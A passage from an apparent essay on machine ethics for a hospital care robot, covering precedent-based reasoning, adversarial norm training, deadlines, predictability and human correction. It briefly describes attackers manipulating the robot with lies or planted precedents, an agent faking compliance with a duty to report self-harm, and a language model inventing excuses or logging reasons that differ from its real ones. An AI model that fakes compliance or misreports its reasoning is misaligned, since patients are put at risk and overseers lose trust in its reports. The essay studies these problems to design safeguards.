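If a robot withdraws conclusions when it learns something new, people can make it withdraw them by lying. If a visitor says that a doctor has cancelled the dose and the care robot believes it, the robot no longer has a reason to call. Someone could also plant a bad precedent. Under Canavotto's method for handling conflicting precedents, one decision that contradicts case 1 is enough to stop the robot from calling in case B.

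Fixed moral axioms give some protection against bad teaching. In 2022, Olson suggested teaching a machine reversed norms to see whether it still classified hitting people as wrong. Olson and Forbus (2023) reported such a test in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. They took 133 descriptions of misbehaviour, such as a child hitting a brother or a boy entering the girls' bathroom, from psychological studies of how people distinguish morality from convention. They then reversed the evaluations to create an "Inverted World" in which hitting people and eating with one's fingers were both obligatory.

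One program accepted whatever norms it was taught. Another was also taught norms but had five axioms as well. Four prohibited harming others, treating them unfairly, restricting their freedom and blocking their access to resources, and the fifth required helping them. This program accepted a taught norm only if the axioms did not settle the matter. It applied the axioms using a large store of general knowledge, from which it could infer, for example, that kicking a dog is a way of harming someone.

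The table shows how many answers were correct for the 109 different norms in the data. For a convention, the correct answer was to accept the reversed version, since a visitor to the Inverted World should follow local table manners.

| Type of norm | Number tested | Correct without axioms | Correct with axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, based on a prohibition | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Moral, based on the duty to help | 7 | 0 | 1 |
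| Conventional | 75 | 75 | 74 |

The program made its one mistake about conventions because it linked talking back to a teacher with harm. Its failures on the duty to help arose because an obligation to help people doesn't make every way of helping them obligatory, so it couldn't infer an obligation to help a particular injured person. A prohibition on harming people, by contrast, rules out every way of harming them.

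The experiment shows that axioms can protect prohibitions from hostile teaching. The perfect score is less impressive because Olson and Forbus added missing concepts to the program's knowledge by hand. They also chose the label that fitted the axioms when the psychological studies conflicted on whether a norm was moral.

More importantly, the Inverted World reversed evaluations but not facts. The visitor's lie about the cancelled dose would not conflict with any axiom. The best reply is to require stronger evidence for facts that would remove a protection. For instance, the robot could accept a cancellation only from the hospital's prescribing record. That would stop the visitor, but not someone with access to the record. A strict rule is equally vulnerable to lies about the facts it uses.

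### The order of cases

Under the reason model, early decisions restrict later ones, so a patient's treatment can depend on who came first. Suppose a nurse thinks the robot's promise means it should not call in case B. The nurse would prefer it to call for another patient, who has missed a dose and was promised privacy but hasn't refused anything.

Whether the other patient gets help can depend on which case comes first. If case B comes first and the nurse cites only the promise as the reason not to call, precedent forbids a call for the other patient. If the other patient comes first, the nurse has the robot call because of the missed dose, and that decision ranks the missed dose above the promise. The nurse can still decide against a call in case B by citing the refusal and the promise together.

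One reply is to keep a robot's own choices from becoming precedents. The robot in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* delivers packages across a bridge from which people sometimes fall into the water. If it cannot rescue someone without pushing someone else off the bridge, and has no priority between these duties, it picks one at random. That choice does not bind it later, but when a moral judge corrects the robot, the correction applies to every later situation with the same relevant facts.

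This prevents an arbitrary choice by the robot from becoming policy, but the order of the judge's corrections still matters. A hospital committee could reduce the effect by deciding related cases together before entering any of them in the record.

The order in which an agent receives instructions should sometimes affect how it interprets them. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) considers an agent that must track a woman's changing wishes about who may learn of her health conditions. If she forbids all sharing and then tells the agent to inform her children, she has made an exception, but if she gives the same instructions in reverse order, she has probably changed her mind. In the calculus Olson developed for such instructions, the outcome of a conflict between an obligation and a broader prohibition can likewise depend on which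 came first.

### Excuses

No two patients are exactly alike, so a robot could always find some difference between a new case and a precedent it would otherwise have to follow. The reason model, like the Raz/Simpson conditions, lets it depart from that precedent only because of a difference that counts against calling. The robot can't avoid a call by citing the colour of the curtains, for example, because that isn't listed as a factor.

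An excuse that enters the record also binds the robot in later cases, which acts as a check on its excuses. If the hospital keeps the robot's choices out of the record to deal with the problem of order, it loses this check and would need people to review the excuses instead.

The limit on excuses also depends on who controls the list of factors. If a language model can add factors, it could probably produce one to support any conclusion. The hospital could require a person to approve each new factor before the robot relies on it, but then the robot could not respond immediately to an important fact that nobody anticipated.

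An agent might also appear to comply with a duty without fulfilling it. For example, a therapist chatbot that has to report a risk of self-harm might call a number that does not belong to an emergency service. The guard in Jahn and colleagues' chatbot can reject such a call.

### Deadlines

A robot that draws revisable conclusions can always look for one more fact before acting, but it may face a deadline, such as when a patient needs a dose by noon. The preface to *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2023), the proceedings of a conference on the limits of automated behaviour, lists computation time among the known obstacles to ethical machines.

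Stenseke (2024) uses a salad bar to illustrate the problem in *On the computational complexity of ethics*. If you pick the ingredients you like from a selection of thirty, you need only thirty quick judgments. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may be disgusting together even if each is delicious separately. To be sure of the best salad, you would have to consider more than a billion combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second. Moral reasons raise the same difficulty if their combined force can differ from the sum of their separate forces.

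Stenseke surveys similar results about planning, prediction, logic and learning, and concludes that perfect moral machines, which would always find the answer that a moral theory treats as best, are impossible. This conclusion depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that some problems can't be solved quickly even though proposed solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Stenseke acknowledges that the results may matter little for many practical systems.

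They also do not favour strict rules over defeasible ones. In the 2025 thesis, Stenseke argues that following rules only looks simple, because an agent may need to know a great deal to tell whether a rule applies. The 2024 survey also includes a defeasible logic of obligation and permission that computers can run quickly, although it can express only simple statements and their negations. Checking a decision against precedents is also fast. Finding out which facts matter is likely to be the slow part for the care robot.

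Designers can do some of the work in advance. *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) compared three programs in a simulation with ten situations, each offering several actions with values between −40 and 40. One program tried every action, then compared all the results each time a situation recurred. Another chose any action with a positive value, which was faster but gave worse results. The third found the best action and stored it as a rule for that situation. It reached the same optimum as the first program in a twentieth of the computing time.

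The third program never reconsiders a stored rule. This is safe in the simulation, where the best action in a situation never changes, but in a hospital a new fact can change which action is best. The program also learned by trying every action, including the most harmful ones, which no hospital would allow.

A more suitable design would keep looking for exceptions until shortly before the deadline and then act on its best current conclusion. In case B it might have no conclusion and would need a fallback, such as cautious default rules.

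### Predicting the robot

A patient may want to know whether the robot will keep its promise of privacy before telling it about a missed dose, but under Jahn and colleagues' design, the patient could not always tell. When two duties conflict and neither has priority, the decision-making module chooses between them, perhaps by estimating how serious the danger is and whether intervention would work. The patient can't see those estimates. A robot that chooses at random, as the one on the bridge does, is even harder to predict.

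People can predict courts and colleagues who allow exceptions because they know the main reasons and how those reasons usually rank. The robot could help by explaining in advance whether precedent requires a call, forbids it or leaves the matter open. It could also make more careful promises. If it told patients that it would keep a missed dose private unless the delay was dangerous, case B would arise less often.

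Some patients would tell a robot less if it decided case by case whether to keep what they said confidential. A strict rule of confidentiality is easier to rely on, and some people may admit a missed dose only under such a rule. For them, a robot that weighs each case could lead to worse results even if it weighs every case well.

### The advantage of being correctable

In an earlier version of the example, the therapist chatbot has only the rules about privacy and patients' wishes, and no rule about reporting harm. When the patient writes about going to the park, it keeps the patient's location private and does nothing. The moral advisor, a person or committee with authority over the chatbot's moral rules, then tells it that it should have reported the danger. The chatbot adds a rule about foreseeable harm and ranks it above privacy, but still protects the privacy of patients who are not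 at risk.

A privacy rule without exceptions would have failed in the same way, and the designers would have had to rewrite or abandon it. Designers are bound to overlook something, so it is an advantage that people can correct the agent one case at a time.

But in the example, the correction comes only after the chatbot has failed to act, and only because someone was watching. The moral advisor could also be wrong. Since a manipulator could exploit the same openness to correction, the design gives the advisor the final say over the rules. Jahn and colleagues reported two proof-of-concept implementations but had not yet tested how well the full system responds to advice from real overseers.

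### Four safeguards in case B

Researchers have proposed several ways to limit the damage from a wrong conclusion. They have very different effects in case B.

| Safeguard | What the robot does in case B | Objections it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibitions | Calls or does not call, depending on what the designers prohibited | False teaching, predictability |
| Narrow domain | Reminds the patient, with no power to call against a refusal | Testing, deadlines, predictability |
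| Logged reasons | Makes the same choice as before and records why | Excuses, order of cases |
| Referral to a person | Asks someone and follows the answer | Excuses, order of cases |

Under Olson and Forbus's axioms, the result would depend on how the program classified the options. If it classified overriding a refusal as restricting the patient's freedom, it could not call. The duty to help would probably not change this, because in their test that duty rarely carried over to specific acts. If the program also classified leaving the patient without the dose as harm, both options would be wrong.

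Olson and Forbus accept such contradictions. They think it is useful for a machine to detect that it faces a dilemma, such as a surgeon having to cut a patient to cure them. The machine would still need some other way to resolve the dilemma.

A narrow domain makes the robot's job easier to specify and test. Stenseke thinks that benchmarks for particular domains are feasible, but that no general benchmark could measure moral competence, because a robot in a classroom and a car in fast traffic need such different abilities. In case B, however, restricting the robot to reminders means that if the patient ignores them, the nurses have to discover the missed dose themselves.

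Logging lets staff find and correct a bad decision afterwards, which may be too late for this patient. The log would also contain the information the patient wanted to keep private, so the hospital would have to restrict access to it. If a language model writes the log, the reason it records may not be the one that produced the decision.

Referral is the most useful of the four in case B, especially if the robot consults the patient first. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that a machine needs to know when to consider refusing a request, how to justify a refusal and when to let the user override it. The robot could explain the danger and ask the patient to release it from the promise. If the patient agreed but still refused a nurse, the only remaining considerations would be the missed dose and the refusal, and the robot would have to call, as in case 1.

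If the patient did not release it, the robot could describe the case to a doctor on duty without identifying the patient. If no doctor replied in time, the robot would have to use the fallback its designers had chosen. The hospital should tell patients about that fallback before they confide in the robot.

With these arrangements, the objections about order, excuses and deadlines look manageable, provided that people control the record and the list of factors. The other three objections remain stronger. The robot may still overlook a fact that no test included, believe a plausible lie, or surprise a patient whose case the precedents do not settle.

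A short, fixed list of considerations would make the robot easier to test and predict, and give a liar fewer ways to mislead it with invented facts. But the robot would miss any exception that depended on something outside the list. If the patient in case B refused because the dose had made her ill the day before, a robot with only the four original considerations could not take that into account.
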